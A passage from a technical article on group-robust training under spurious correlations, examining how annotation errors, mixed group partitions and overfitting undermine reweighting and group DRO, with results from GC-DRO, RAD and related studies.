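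They also used three datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. CMNIST contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the colour usually matches whether the digit is below 5. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and negation words are correlated with contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments that are toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for group upweighting at four error rates, for retraining without weights, and for RAD, which uses no annotations of the spurious attribute in training.

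| Dataset | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | No weights | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 44.3 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| CMNIST | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 94.1 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| CivilComments | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 58.6 | 81.6 |

MultiNLI fits the theory best, since an error rate of 10% removes almost all the benefit of the weights. On CelebA, group weights also correct for the rarity of blond hair, and errors about gender don't affect that correction, so the comparison with 44.3% makes CelebA look less affected by errors than it is. Balancing only the two hair colours gives 73.9%, and relative to that figure, an error rate of 20% removes more than half of what the group annotations add.

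The Waterbirds row barely changes because Stromberg and colleagues retrained on data from the validation set, where each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and on water. With $\pi_0=1/4$, the formula for $\pi_{\text{bal}}$ gives 1/4 at every error rate, so the flat row doesn't show that Waterbirds is robust to annotation errors. In its training set only 5% of each class is bias-conflicting, and with equal classes the formula would predict that $\pi_{\text{bal}}$ falls from 25% to about 13% at an error rate of 5%. CivilComments is similar because mentions of identity are fairly balanced and the main imbalance is between toxic and civil comments. Weighting those two classes alone gives 81.5%.

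Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the benefit of last-layer retraining depends heavily on the group balance of the held-out data. Retraining greatly improves worst-group accuracy when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data, but doesn't improve on ERM when the balance is the same.

Stromberg and colleagues propose RAD (Regularized Annotation of Domains) to deal with noisy annotations. RAD first trains a linear classifier on the network's features with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. They expect the remaining features to be mainly spurious, so the images this classifier gets wrong should be mostly bias-conflicting. RAD then trains a second linear classifier on all the images, with extra weight on the ones the first got wrong.

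At an error rate of 5%, RAD beats annotation-based methods on only two of the five datasets, Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it is ahead even without errors, although Stromberg and colleagues describe it as better at that rate. RAD takes the lead at 10% on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on CMNIST. On CelebA, group downsampling still reaches 84% at a 5% error rate. The type of penalty also matters a lot. With an $\ell_2$ penalty on the first classifier, which shrinks coefficients without removing them, worst-group accuracy falls to 68.4% on CelebA and 51.2% on CivilComments.

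Error rates of this size are plausible. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators got up to 40% of image class labels wrong, and they expect annotations of the spurious attribute to be about as noisy. RAD still relies on a small, correctly annotated set for tuning. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) recommends using a limited annotation budget to improve the quality of such a set. Its method loses little worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the class labels elsewhere are wrong, provided the small group-labeled set is clean.

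### What noisy groups guarantee about the true ones

Real annotation errors often follow a pattern. People may hide their religion in a survey, or a researcher may guess income from zip codes. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) derived a bound that holds for errors of any pattern. They study models that must meet a fairness condition in every group, such as a minimum rate of correct positive predictions. If a model meets the condition on the noisy groups, it violates the condition on a true group by at most the *total variation distance* between the data in the true group and the data in the noisy one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

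When errors leave a group's size unchanged, the distance is at most the share of the true group that is wrongly annotated. But random errors make a small group grow. In the example with 200 waterbirds on land, the group grew to 430 images, 240 of them with water backgrounds, so the distance can be as large as 56% when only 5% of annotations are wrong. A rule that uses only the background would get those 240 images right and score 56% on the noisy group, even though it fails on every waterbird on land. Measuring worst-group accuracy with the same noisy annotations would therefore underestimate the failure.

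Wang, Guo and colleagues propose two ways to protect the true groups. The first enforces the condition on every distribution within a given distance of each noisy group. The second uses a small dataset with both noisy and true group labels to estimate how likely a member of each noisy group is to belong to each true group. It then requires the model to meet the condition under every assignment of examples to groups that fits these estimates.

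In 2020 they tested both robust methods on census data about income and on credit card defaults, with 10% to 50% of the group labels wrong. Ordinary constrained training met the conditions on the noisy groups but violated them on the true ones, and the violations grew with the error rate. Both robust methods met the conditions on the true groups on average at every error rate, but they lowered overall accuracy. The loss was generally larger for the distance-based method, which guards against many distributions that the actual errors couldn't produce.

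### Why weights fade when every example fits

In the cases so far, the weights at least determined what the model learns from. They no longer do once a network fits its whole training set, even if the groups contain no errors. The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier and *separable* data, meaning data whose classes can be divided without error by a flat boundary.

Let $y_i=\pm1$ be the label of example $i$, let $m_i$ be its *margin*, the distance from the boundary (positive if the example is on the correct side), and let $R$ be the length of the parameter vector. When every margin is positive and $R$ is large, the weighted logistic loss is approximately

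$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R\,m_i}=\sum_i e^{-R\,\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{R}\right)}$$

A larger $R$ always lowers this loss further, so $R$ keeps growing during training. The right-hand side shows that giving an example the weight $w_i$ has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\ln w_i/R$. For a waterbird on land with a weight of 86, this shift is 0.45 at $R=10$ but only 0.0045 at $R=1000$. In the limit, gradient descent approaches the *max-margin classifier*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the closest examples:

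$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$$

The weights don't appear in this formula. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation. A weight of 86 is equivalent to 86 copies of the same image, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the closest points. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes the effect formally, including for weights a model learns during training.

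*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* extends the result to a broad class of methods whose weights change during training, including group DRO. In the proof for linear models with squared loss, the gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input $x_i$, so every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination can be added to the starting parameters to fit every label. Two methods that start from the same parameters and reach zero training error therefore end with the same parameters, whatever weights they used.

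The paper illustrates this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, on which ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converge to the same parameters. The theorem also covers neural networks, but only very wide ones, which behave almost like linear models during training, and it assumes training runs long enough. The title's claim is therefore about the model that training converges to, and a researcher who stops earlier can still get a different one.

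Whether a max-margin classifier relies on the background depends on its bias towards memorising fewer examples, which Sagawa and colleagues derive from the margin in their 2020 study of very large models. Maximising the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest parameters that give every example at least a fixed margin, and memorising an example makes the parameters larger. Suppose the bird is too unclear to recognise in 10% of the Waterbirds images. Whatever weight the exceptions get, a classifier based on the bird would have to memorise about 480 images, while one based on the background would have to memorise only the 240 exceptions.

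Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the result can be worse than guessing. In their linear model, a large enough classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong when at most about one example in 2,000 is bias-conflicting and the background is much easier to read than the bird. A small classifier with reweighting can keep this error below a quarter in a similar setting.

### What happens in trained networks

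Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this effect in ordinary networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship after 1,000 epochs. They also combined nine runs for each weighting by majority vote, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed about as often, at 78%. In 2025, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* repeated experiments of this kind and also found a strong early effect that then faded.

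The fading can take much longer than normal training. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas researchers typically train BERT for three or four. More recently, Hill and colleagues found that the retrained last layer approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly. The limit therefore describes a model poorly after a short training run, though it explains the direction in which long training moves the model.

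In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues measured how model size affects worst-group error when clean groups are reweighted. On CelebA, the smallest network got 12.4% of the worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. In wider networks, training error fell to zero but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of image features. With 90 combinations, the worst-group test error was 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%.

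A similar failure can develop within a single training run. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, either by sampling the smaller class more often or by giving it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply as training went on and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the smallest group in the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, because each of its examples counts so heavily.

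However, they also found that with suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy generally improved with model size. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept improving even among models that fit every training example. Their networks were pretrained, which may help explain the difference from the 2020 results. Fitting the training set is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model relies on the spurious attribute.

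### Restoring the effect of the weights

Early stopping and strong regularization, the remedies already mentioned for group DRO, keep the weights relevant because both keep $R$ moderate, so the shift $\ln w_i/R$ doesn't become negligible. LaBonte and colleagues found that well-chosen early stopping appears to prevent most of the collapse. Byrd and Lipton found that an $\ell_2$ penalty restores some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, doesn't restore it, as expected, since dropout doesn't penalise large parameters.

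The penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* proves for wide networks with squared loss that if the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Byrd and Lipton also raise the practical objection that if the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, a weight of 86 no longer has a fixed meaning, and the researcher has to tune the weights and the penalty together.

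Unlike reweighting, subsampling removes images and so changes what the network has to memorise. Suppose again that 10% of the birds are unrecognisable. In the balanced subsample of 224 Waterbirds images, a classifier based on the bird has to memorise about 22 images and one based on the background has to memorise 112, so relying on the bird now requires less memorisation. In the 2020 experiments, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data.

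However, balancing classes this way can lower worst-group accuracy, as LaBonte and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds there would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. They propose removing only part of the larger class and correcting the remaining imbalance by sampling. Of the class-balancing methods they compared, this gave the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but plain subsampling did better on CelebA.

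One can also change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the usual losses and replace it with a power of the margin. For a power $k$, the weighted loss at large $R$ is approximately

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(R\,m_i)^k}=R^{-k}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i^k}$$

Since $R$ is now a common factor, its growth doesn't cancel the weights. In 2021 experiments, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with this loss than with weighted cross-entropy.

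Last-layer retraining often avoids the problem because the retraining data are often not separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but need to be larger than usual. For two Gaussian classes and squared loss, let $\pi$ be the smaller class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

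$$w=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, that ratio is 4, but the correct weight is 7. If $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no finite weight is large enough. In a test on CelebA, the best weight was larger with fewer retraining images, as the formula predicts.

### Telling the two failures apart

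If a weighted model does badly on waterbirds on land, these results suggest first checking its accuracy on the training images that really show waterbirds on land. Someone has to identify those images by looking at the backgrounds. If the model gets nearly all of them right but fails on new ones, it has probably memorised them. If it gets many of them wrong, memorisation can't be the main cause, and most of the weight may have gone to other images.

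If the test groups are clean, worst-group accuracy that peaks early in training and then declines points to overfitting, whereas bad groups can keep it low from the start. Comparing upweighting with subsampling can also help identify the problem. In Stromberg and colleagues' model, faulty annotations harm both methods equally, because both produce the same mixture of data. If subsampling does much better in practice, the groups contain useful information and the network has stopped responding to the weights. If the two do equally badly, bad groups are the most likely cause, although a very small subsample can also do badly because it has too few images.

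A researcher can check the smallest group by looking at a few dozen of its images. In the example with 2% groups and 5% errors, more than half of the images marked "waterbird on land" show water, so looking at fifty would be enough to notice the problem. The researcher can then correct the annotations and retrain only the last layer, with a strong penalty, once with the old annotations and once with the new. This classifier has little capacity to memorise examples, so a large difference between the two runs would suggest that the annotation errors caused reweighting to fail.

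## Experiments with groups built to mix the two kinds of sample

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues deliberately mixed bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples within groups, as annotation errors do by accident, to test whether group weights fail in trained networks as the coverage argument predicts. They used one photograph dataset and two text datasets, and trained each method twice on each dataset, once with a clean partition and once with a mixed one. They measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups both in testing and in choosing the settings, so a drop from the clean version to the mixed one comes from the groups used in training.

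### How the groups mix samples

For CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute, Zhou and colleagues divided the 162,770 training photographs into two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

In group 1, half the women are blond and all the men have dark hair. In group 2, half the men are blond and all the women have dark hair. Group 2 contains all the blond men, but it also has 35 dark-haired women for each of them, so a method can't give the blond men more weight without also giving those women more.

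In MultiNLI, negation words are correlated with contradiction. They split these words into two sets and spread the sentence pairs that contain them over two groups. In the table, "other" means that the first sentence implies the second or leaves open whether it is true.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation word | 191,341 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nobody" or "nothing", contradiction | 0 | 1,406 | 0 |
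| "Nobody" or "nothing", other | 0 | 0 | 466 |
| "No" or "never", contradiction | 0 | 0 | 9,897 |
| "No" or "never", other | 0 | 3,065 | 0 |

About 30% of the pairs without negation words are contradictions. To bring the share of contradictions among pairs with "nobody" or "nothing" down to the same level, each pair in group 3 would have to count seven times as much as a pair in group 2. For "no" and "never", each pair in group 2 would have to count about seven and a half times as much as a pair in group 3, so no weighting of the groups can do both.

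The last collection, FDCL18, has about 100,000 tweets labeled abusive, hateful, spam or normal. The spurious attribute is dialect, which an existing classifier assigned to one of four categories: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or other. The "clean" groups therefore depend on predictions too, although Zhou and colleagues note that such predictions correlate highly with self-reported race. The clean partition has 16 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label, while the mixed partition has one group for each dialect. About 60% of the African American English tweets are labeled abusive and 21% normal, compared with 18% and 65% of the White-aligned tweets. Weighting a whole dialect up or down doesn't change these shares.

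### What mixing did to worst-group accuracy

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the photographs and the language model RoBERTa on the text. They compared ERM, resampling with equal shares for all groups, two versions of group DRO, and their own group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO). One version of group DRO uses the gradual weight updates from the Waterbirds paper. The other is greedy and gives the groups with the highest loss as much weight as a cap allows. Sagawa and colleagues had found the greedy version worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute that result to how the earlier code averaged losses within a batch, which gave too little weight to examples from large groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

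| Method | CelebA, clean | CelebA, mixed | MultiNLI, clean | MultiNLI, mixed | FDCL18, clean | FDCL18, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (uses no groups) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Resampling | 86.8 | 44.2 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 55.4 | 26.1 |
| Group DRO, gradual | 86.1 | 42.9 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 56.0 | 35.2 |
| Group DRO, greedy | 88.2 | 46.0 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 56.8 | 36.2 |
| GC-DRO | 88.8 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 48.4 |

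With mixed groups, both versions of group DRO score within six points of ERM on every dataset. Compared with clean groups, they lose more than 40 points on CelebA, about 20 on FDCL18, and between five and eight on MultiNLI. Resampling does worse than ERM on MultiNLI even with clean groups, so its results there aren't informative about mixing.

The CelebA result is the most dramatic, but the coverage argument explains less of it than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues designed this partition so that group weights could not remove the correlation. By the stricter standard, equal shares for all four combinations, they succeeded. But the counts do allow a weighting that makes hair colour independent of gender. Let each photograph in group 2 count $r$ times as much as one in group 1. Independence requires

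$$22{,}880\,(65{,}487+1{,}387\,r)=1{,}387\,r\,(22{,}880+48{,}749\,r)$$

The terms in $r$ cancel, which leaves

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{22{,}880\times 65{,}487}{1{,}387\times 48{,}749}}\approx 4.7$$

Group 2 then has about 69% of the total weight, and 8.3% of the men and 8.3% of the women are blond.

Group DRO is unlikely to move toward this weighting, because it sets the weights by each group's average loss. A network that misclassifies every blond man is wrong on only 2.7% of group 2. Group 1, where the network has to separate 22,880 blond women from as many dark-haired ones, probably has the higher loss. Even the right weighting would give blond men under 2% of the total weight, and no weighting of these two groups can give them more than 2.7%. Equal weighting of the clean groups gives them 25%.

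I think the 40-point drop has two causes. The mixed groups keep some of the correlation with gender, and they also make it impossible to correct for how rare blond hair is.

In Stromberg and colleagues' last-layer experiments, balancing hair colour alone gave most of the improvement on CelebA, so the second loss may well be the larger.

On FDCL18, resampling by dialect does worse than no weighting at all. Zhou and colleagues report in their poster that ERM scores 34.3% on normal tweets in African American English, so it mislabels about two thirds of them. Resampling raises the share of African American English tweets from 12% to 25% of the data and more than doubles the share of Hispanic ones. Most tweets in both groups are abusive, so the network sees many more examples that pair these dialects with abuse, which would explain the drop to 26.1%. Average accuracy rises slightly, from 79.7%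 to 80.7%, so resampling would look like an improvement to someone who checked only the average.

### How GC-DRO weights examples within a group

GC-DRO keeps the groups but lets the examples inside each group have different weights. An example's weight, relative to its weight in ERM, is the product of a group factor and a within-group factor:

$$w(x,y,g)=\frac{q(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}\times n_g\,q(x,y\mid g)$$

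Here $p_{\text{train}}(g)$ is the group's share of the training data, $q(g)$ is the share of the total weight it gets, $n_g$ is its size, and $q(x,y\mid g)$ is the example's share of the group's weight. With $N$ training examples in all, the constraints are

$$q(g)\le\frac{p_{\text{train}}(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac1N\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g}$$

The group factor is therefore at most $1/\alpha$, and the within-group factor lies between $n_g/N$ and $1/\beta$. On CelebA with mixed groups, Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the group factor can be as high as 5 and the within-group factor as high as 10.

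Training alternates between the model and the two sets of weights:

1. Draw a batch and update a running average of each group's loss.
2. Give the groups with the highest average loss the largest factor the cap allows, until the total weight runs out.
3. Adjust the model, with each example's loss multiplied by both of its factors.
4. Once per epoch, rank the examples within each group by loss. Give those at the top the factor $1/\beta$ and all the others the minimum, $n_g/N$.

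The ranking happens less often than the group update because sorting a large dataset is slow and frequent changes can make training unstable. For FDCL18, the smallest of the three datasets, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ranking only when worst-group accuracy on the validation set fell.

The within-group factors have to average one, which determines the fraction of each group that gets the higher factor:

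$$f_g=\beta\,\frac{N-n_g}{N-\beta n_g}$$

This fraction shrinks as the group grows. (The paper's pseudocode omits the $\beta$ in the denominator, which would give every group the same fraction, and the factors would no longer average one.) The fraction depends on group size because of the lower bound $1/N$, which keeps the minimum weight of ordinary examples in a large group fairly high and leaves less weight for the difficult ones. Without the bound, GC-DRO would concentrate on the hardest tenth of every group and give the rest no weight. Zhou and colleagues wanted GC-DRO to pick out only a few badly handled examples from the large groups.

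On CelebA, the formula gives 3.4% of group 1 and 7.1% of group 2, or about 3,780 and 3,640 photographs. The 3,640 from group 2 could include all 1,387 blond men if they are harder for the network than nearly everyone else in the group. Each would then count about 32 times as much as an ordinary dark-haired woman in group 2. Together they would have 27% of the group's weight, up from 2.7%. Weighting whole groups could not produce this increase.

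The best $\beta$ depends on how mixed the groups are. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for clean groups and between 0.1 and 0.25 for mixed ones. With clean groups on MultiNLI, a larger $\beta$ and a smaller $\alpha$ tended to work better, because they make GC-DRO behave more like plain group DRO. With mixed groups, the exact values mattered less.

### Which samples got the extra weight

To check that GC-DRO worked for the intended reason, Zhou and colleagues recorded the weight of every MultiNLI example during training with the mixed groups, then averaged them for each combination of label and negation. Group DRO gave most weight to the large group without negation words and less to the small groups. GC-DRO gave higher weights to the bias-conflicting samples, the pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions.

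The average weights differed moderately. In the poster, their colour scale runs from 0.3 to 1.0 for group DRO and from 0.4 to 2.0 for GC-DRO, where 1 is an example's weight in ERM. If the ends of the scale mark the extremes, GC-DRO on average gave no combination more than five times the weight of another. To remove the link between negation and contradiction, non-contradictions with negation words would need about 7.4 times the weight of contradictions with negation words. GC-DRO seems to have weakened the correlation without removing it, and that was enough to bring worst-group accuracy within three points of group DRO with clean groups.

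GC-DRO relies on high loss to identify the examples that break the correlation, but examples with wrong labels also have a high loss. Even in the best case on CelebA, where all the blond men get the higher factor, about 2,250 other photographs in group 2 also get it.

The extra weight also lowers average accuracy. With mixed groups, average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3% for GC-DRO and 95.8% for group DRO. On FDCL18 it was 72.0% against 79.4%, but average accuracy there was also low with clean groups, at about 70% for both versions of group DRO. The drop on FDCL18 therefore seems to come from handling the rare combinations better, whichever method does it. On MultiNLI the difference was only about one point.

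### Would anyone use such groups?

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* objects that the groups look unrealistic, and this is hard to dispute for CelebA and MultiNLI. Zhou and colleagues themselves call these partitions adversarial. Building the CelebA groups requires knowing the gender and hair colour of everyone in the photographs, and anyone who knew both could use the clean partition instead.

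The objection doesn't apply to the dialect groups. A team worried about unfair treatment of African American English could easily divide its tweets by dialect and ask for equal performance across the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* notes that people often choose groups based on the annotations they have, or because they want fairness for particular groups. Its experiments are meant to simulate realistic choices, and they include groups based on the spurious attribute alone, as the dialect groups are.

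Zhou and colleagues also tested groups that were formed automatically. They converted the FDCL18 tweets into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a network that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and divided them into eight clusters with the K-means algorithm. Worst-group accuracy was 34.2% for resampling, 32.8% for gradual group DRO and 34.5% for greedy group DRO, about the same as the 34.3% for ERM. GC-DRO reached 45.1%, but its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points over the five runs, and its average accuracy was 70.7%, compared with about 80% for the other methods. Its advantage of about ten points in worst-group accuracy is still large compared with the uncertainty in the two averages, but five runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

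Clustering is also an established way to get groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes GEORGE as a baseline, which clusters the features of a network trained with ERM and then runs group DRO on the clusters. The failure with Sentence-BERT clusters need not carry over to GEORGE, because a general-purpose sentence encoder may sort tweets mainly by topic, whereas a network trained on the task has learned features that separate the labels, perhaps including the spurious ones. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the dialects and labels were distributed over their eight clusters, so it's unclear whether some weighting of the clusters would have removed the correlation.

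Missing group labels are another common problem in practice. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO with group labels for only part of the data had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds (44% against 60%) and CelebA (40% against 45%), but higher accuracy on coloured digits (36% against 13%). Missing labels aren't the same as mixed groups, but the Waterbirds and CelebA results are further evidence that group DRO can do worse than ERM when the groups are flawed.

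### Later tests

Researchers have since worked more on the problem of imperfect partitions than on GC-DRO itself. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on MultiNLI, including several that work without group labels in training, but not GC-DRO. The paper's own method learns the group assignments together with the classifier and blends examples to make the smaller group more varied. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, against 76.6% for group DRO with clean labels.

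*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites the work on imperfect partitions and also allows for variation within groups, but it does not use GC-DRO as a baseline either. Its method starts from clean groups and guards against small shifts in the network's internal features. In one test, all the blond men in the CelebA training data were without glasses and all those in the test data wore them. The method's worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for group DRO. GC-DRO could not have prepared a network for blond men with glasses, because reweighting cannot add examples that the training data lacks.

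## Experiments comparing different definitions of the groups

Zhou and colleagues compared one good partition with one bad one. A team correcting a real model usually has more options, because its data have several annotations and any combination of them could define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* compares up to 15 ways of grouping the same data. The researchers trained 306 models on four datasets, which they built so that choosing groups by the most visible gap in accuracy would give the wrong ones.

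### A gap that points to the wrong attribute

Each dataset has a binary label $Y$, a spurious attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$.

| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Spurious attribute $A$ | Second attribute $S$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Foreground colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
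| CelebA (photographs) | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments (text) | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, $A$ matches $Y$ in 95% of the examples with one value of $S$ (the "strong half") and in 80% of those with the other (the "weak half"). Both labels are equally common in each half, so $S$ alone doesn't help predict the label. In the test set, all eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$ are equally common, so $A$ doesn't help there either. The design is modeled on the chest-drain case, where a gap between men and women came from objects in the images.

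Suppose a model uses only $A$. On new data with the same correlations, it is right 95% of the time in the strong half and 80% of the time in the weak half, a gap of 15 points. But it is right 87.5% of the time for each value of $A$, so there is no gap between them. An audit would find a problem only with $S$, even though the model uses only $A$.

The ERM models showed a milder version of this pattern. On validation data with the same correlations as the training data, the accuracy gap between the $S$ groups ranged from 2.9 points on CelebA to 11.6 on the X-rays. The gap between the $A$ groups was smaller on every dataset, at 0.5 to 5.8 points. Overall accuracy was lower on the unbiased test set than on the validation data, by 8.9 points on CelebA and 24.5 on MNIST.

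The paper describes the $S$ gap as pronounced on the test set too, but this is clear only for MNIST, where it was 19 points. On the X-ray test set, the gap was 22 points between patients with and without pacemakers and only 5 between the sexes. A team with an unbiased test set could therefore have identified the right attribute for the X-rays, but most teams don't have one and would have to rely on figures like those from the validation data.

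### What each grouping did

The researchers tested two reweighting methods, group DRO and resampling with equal shares for all groups. They also tested two methods that change the model itself. DomainInd trains a separate classifier for each group, and CFair trains the network to represent different groups in similar ways. They measured performance on the unbiased test set by AUC. This is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

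For the reweighting methods, they formed groups from each attribute alone, from the pairs $(A,Y)$ and $(S,Y)$, and from all three attributes together. They also tried random groups, a division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, finer versions of both pair groupings, and five versions of $(A,Y)$ with different amounts of annotation noise.

Every grouping that captured the combination of $A$ and $Y$ tended to help, and the best raised AUC by more than 0.07. Random groups and groups based on $S$, $(S,Y)$, $Y$ alone or $A$ alone tended to hurt, lowering AUC by up to 0.08. *On Optimal Subgroups for Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, an earlier abstract from 2024, reported the same contrast in a toy image task, where group DRO failed completely when the groups mixed correlated and uncorrelated samples.

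For DomainInd and CFair, grouping by $A$ alone was generally best, and it improved DomainInd's performance by 0.07 on the X-rays. A classifier trained only on patients with pacemakers can't use the pacemaker to tell them apart, so it doesn't need groups that also separate the labels. Grouping by $S$ again hurt performance, lowering CFair's by 0.14 on MNIST.

Across the four datasets and four methods, grouping by $S$ performed worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unaccounted for.

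It isn't obvious why grouping by $S$ should do harm rather than have no effect. The two halves are the same size, so resampling them to equal shares leaves the training distribution unchanged, with a correlation of 0.75 between $A$ and $Y$. Group DRO can move weight towards the weak half, where a model that relies on $A$ has a higher loss. If anything, this should help slightly, because it lowers the correlation, though only to 0.6 even with all the weight on that half.

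Random groups, which also contain no useful information, usually lowered AUC too. The researchers suggest that this is because the correction methods are somewhat worse than ERM when both train on the same distribution. If so, the harm from $S$ groups is mostly the general effect of running such a method with uninformative groups. They advise leaving a model uncorrected when nobody knows whether the available annotations are related to the bias.

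The sizes of the gains and losses depend on the training settings. The researchers tuned general settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, with a weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) of only 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularization or early stopping, so the gains from good groups might be larger with better tuning.

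### Narrowing a gap by grouping on something else

Grouping by $S$ also didn't make the model fairer across $S$, which might have justified the lower AUC. The next table gives accuracy on the worse of the two $S$ groups and the gap between them, averaged over group DRO and resampling. These averages appear to cover all four datasets, because the ERM figure of 70.5% equals the mean of the ERM results on the four.

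| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse $S$ group (%) | Gap between $S$ groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| $S$ | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| $(S,Y)$ | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| $A$ | 69.6 | 7.4 |
| $Y$ | 69.6 | 7.7 |
| Random | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| $(A,Y)$ | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting | 77.2 | 4.0 |
| $(Y,S,A)$ | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Grouping by $(A,Y)$ raised accuracy on the worse $S$ group by 7.4 points, even though those groups are defined without $S$. This gain is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points. The table is weaker evidence that $(A,Y)$ groups halve the gap, because the gaps varied more between runs, with standard deviations of about 2 to 4.5 points. The small losses from grouping by $S$ are within the variation between runs. On average, grouping by $S$ brought no improvement for the $S$ groups and did about as well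 as grouping at random.

The gap between the $S$ groups comes from the model's use of $A$, which works better in one half than in the other. This source of the gap disappears if the model stops using $A$, but giving one half more weight barely changes how useful $A$ is to the model.

A disparity between two groups is therefore not enough to justify reweighting them. The researchers still recommend measuring performance on the groups one cares about, but they argue that training may need to use different groups.

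### Finer groups and noisy annotations

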